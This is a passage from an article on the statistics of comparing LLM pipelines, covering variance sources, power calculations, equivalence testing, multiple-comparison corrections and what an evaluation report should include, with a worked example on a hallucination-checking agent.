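where *V*<sub>questions</sub> measures how much the true difference varies from question to question, and *V*<sub>runs</sub> is the combined run-to-run variance of the two arms. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. For models that answer about half correctly, the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 with pairing and 2 to 4 with both.

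However, repeats can't replace new questions, because they leave *V*<sub>questions</sub>/*n* unchanged. In Online-CADCOM, repeated runs of the same prompt barely differed, so 144 different prompts would have been nearly three times as informative for the same number of calls. For the same reason, Wang warns against using the spread of scores across repeated runs as the only error bar when the result is meant to apply to new questions.

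Some variation comes from choices that an evaluator usually makes only once, such as the judge model and the wording of its prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that accounting for this variation made standard errors about two to three times as large in two applications. Adding questions doesn't reduce this part of the error. Using the same judge for both arms cancels only the errors that affect both equally.

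An evaluator can test the whole procedure by comparing two runs of the baseline. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for paired and clustered comparisons, notes that a model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between two runs of the same pipeline, its error bars are too small.

### A study too small for its own result

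In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) tested VerifyAgent, a system that checks research hypotheses against published papers. One instance of a model looks for support, another challenges it and a third settles disputes. Each claim marked as supported must come with a short quotation from a paper's abstract. The baseline was a single critic that reviewed the evidence in one pass. The hallucination rate comes from an automatic audit of the links between claims and quotations.

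| | Outputs | Hallucination rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyAgent | 38 | 21.7% | 5.4 points |
| Single critic | 34 | 25.9% | 6.3 points |

The analysis treated the two arms as independent, so the standard error of the difference is

√(5.4² + 6.3²) = 8.3 points.

The observed difference of 4.2 points is half its standard error, and Eze reports *p* = 0.613. The 95% interval runs from 20 points lower for VerifyAgent to 12 points higher.

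A power calculation estimates how many outputs would have been enough. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number per arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*SD*<sub>1</sub>² + *SD*<sub>2</sub>²) / *d*²,

where *d* is the true difference. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of its sample size gives standard deviations of 33.3 and 36.7 points. With *d* = 4.2, the formula gives about 1,100 outputs per arm, roughly 30 times as many as the study had. At its actual size, the study had 80% power only for a difference of about 23 points, which would mean reducing the critic's rate from 26% to 3%.

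Both arms used the same 40 hypotheses, so the analysis could be paired. If the two arms' rates had a correlation of 0.5 across hypotheses, about 550 hypotheses would be enough to detect a difference of 4.2 points.

Wang's rule of thumb for planning a new comparison, based on many pairs of models, is that the variance of a paired difference is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's score. The table applies this rule to a baseline in which 25% of answers fail, with one run per question.

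| True difference | Independent questions for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 |
| 5 points | 590 |
| 3 points | 1,640 |
| 2 points | 3,680 |

The rule comes from accuracy tests, so a pilot study of the actual pipelines would give a better estimate. Fewer questions are needed if the two arms usually fail on the same questions, as in the 200-question example, where the variance was 0.15 instead of 0.21.

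Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a 3-point difference. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. The suggestion is still reasonable because the example leaves out variation between runs, which would increase the number needed.

### "No difference detected" and "no large difference"

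Eze calls the two hallucination rates "comparable" in the abstract but describes a "directional hallucination reduction" in the results section. The data establish neither claim, because the study detected no difference (*p* = 0.613), but its results would also fit a difference of 10 or 15 points in VerifyAgent's favor.

To show that two pipelines perform similarly, an evaluator has to choose the largest acceptable difference and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. In the usual equivalence test at the 5% level, the whole 90% interval must lie within that bound. For VerifyAgent, the interval runs from 18 points lower to 9 points higher, so the study can rule out only differences larger than about 18 points. With the same standard deviations and no true difference, the study would need about 840 outputs per arm to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

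The bound should reflect the harm an error could do, and the evaluator should set it before seeing the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. Otherwise the evaluator could easily pick a bound that the interval happens to satisfy. A developer who wants to remove an expensive checking step needs an equivalence test, because a small study can fail to detect the harm from removing it. If a study wasn't designed to test equivalence, the evaluator can at least report the smallest difference it could have detected, as Khan and Bhuyan did.

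### Several constraints and one main outcome

If a developer tests seven useless constraints at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it to 0.007. Keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about 59% more questions. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

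Menxhiqi and Marinova applied the Bonferroni correction to three planned comparisons and labeled their other tests exploratory. One of their main findings, that the JSON format alone increases off-list names, is among the exploratory results. The increase appeared in all six models, with *p* below 0.002 each time, so it is unlikely to be a result of running many tests. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for the repeated prompts or the detector's errors.

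Choosing among outcomes creates the same problem. An evaluator could report the share of unsupported claims, the share of affected answers or the number of failures per answer, and could count or exclude abstentions. With enough options, one may favor the constraint by chance. The evaluator should therefore choose one main outcome, its denominator, the treatment of abstentions, the main comparison and the number of questions in advance. NAAIMES describes such preregistration as best practice, and Cochran's comparison of RAG with a wiki is one example.

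The developer should also adjust prompts on different questions from those in the final test. Otherwise, the constrained prompt may fit quirks of the test questions, giving it an advantage the baseline prompt lacks. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With that split, a comparison that needs 600 test questions would require at least 2,000 in total, but NAAIMES adds that the number of tuning questions usually matters more than their share of the total.

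### What a report must state

To let a reader recompute the result, a report should include:

- the number of questions, runs per question and claims per answer in each arm, and any documents or templates that questions share;
- a results file with a row for each question, run and arm, giving the numbers of supported and unsupported claims and marking abstentions and missing outputs;
- the main outcome, its exact formula and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results;
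- the difference between the arms, its interval, the test used and the unit that the analysis treated as independent;
- every comparison made, including those that found nothing, and any correction for their number;
- the prompts, model versions, providers and settings for both the pipelines and the judge.
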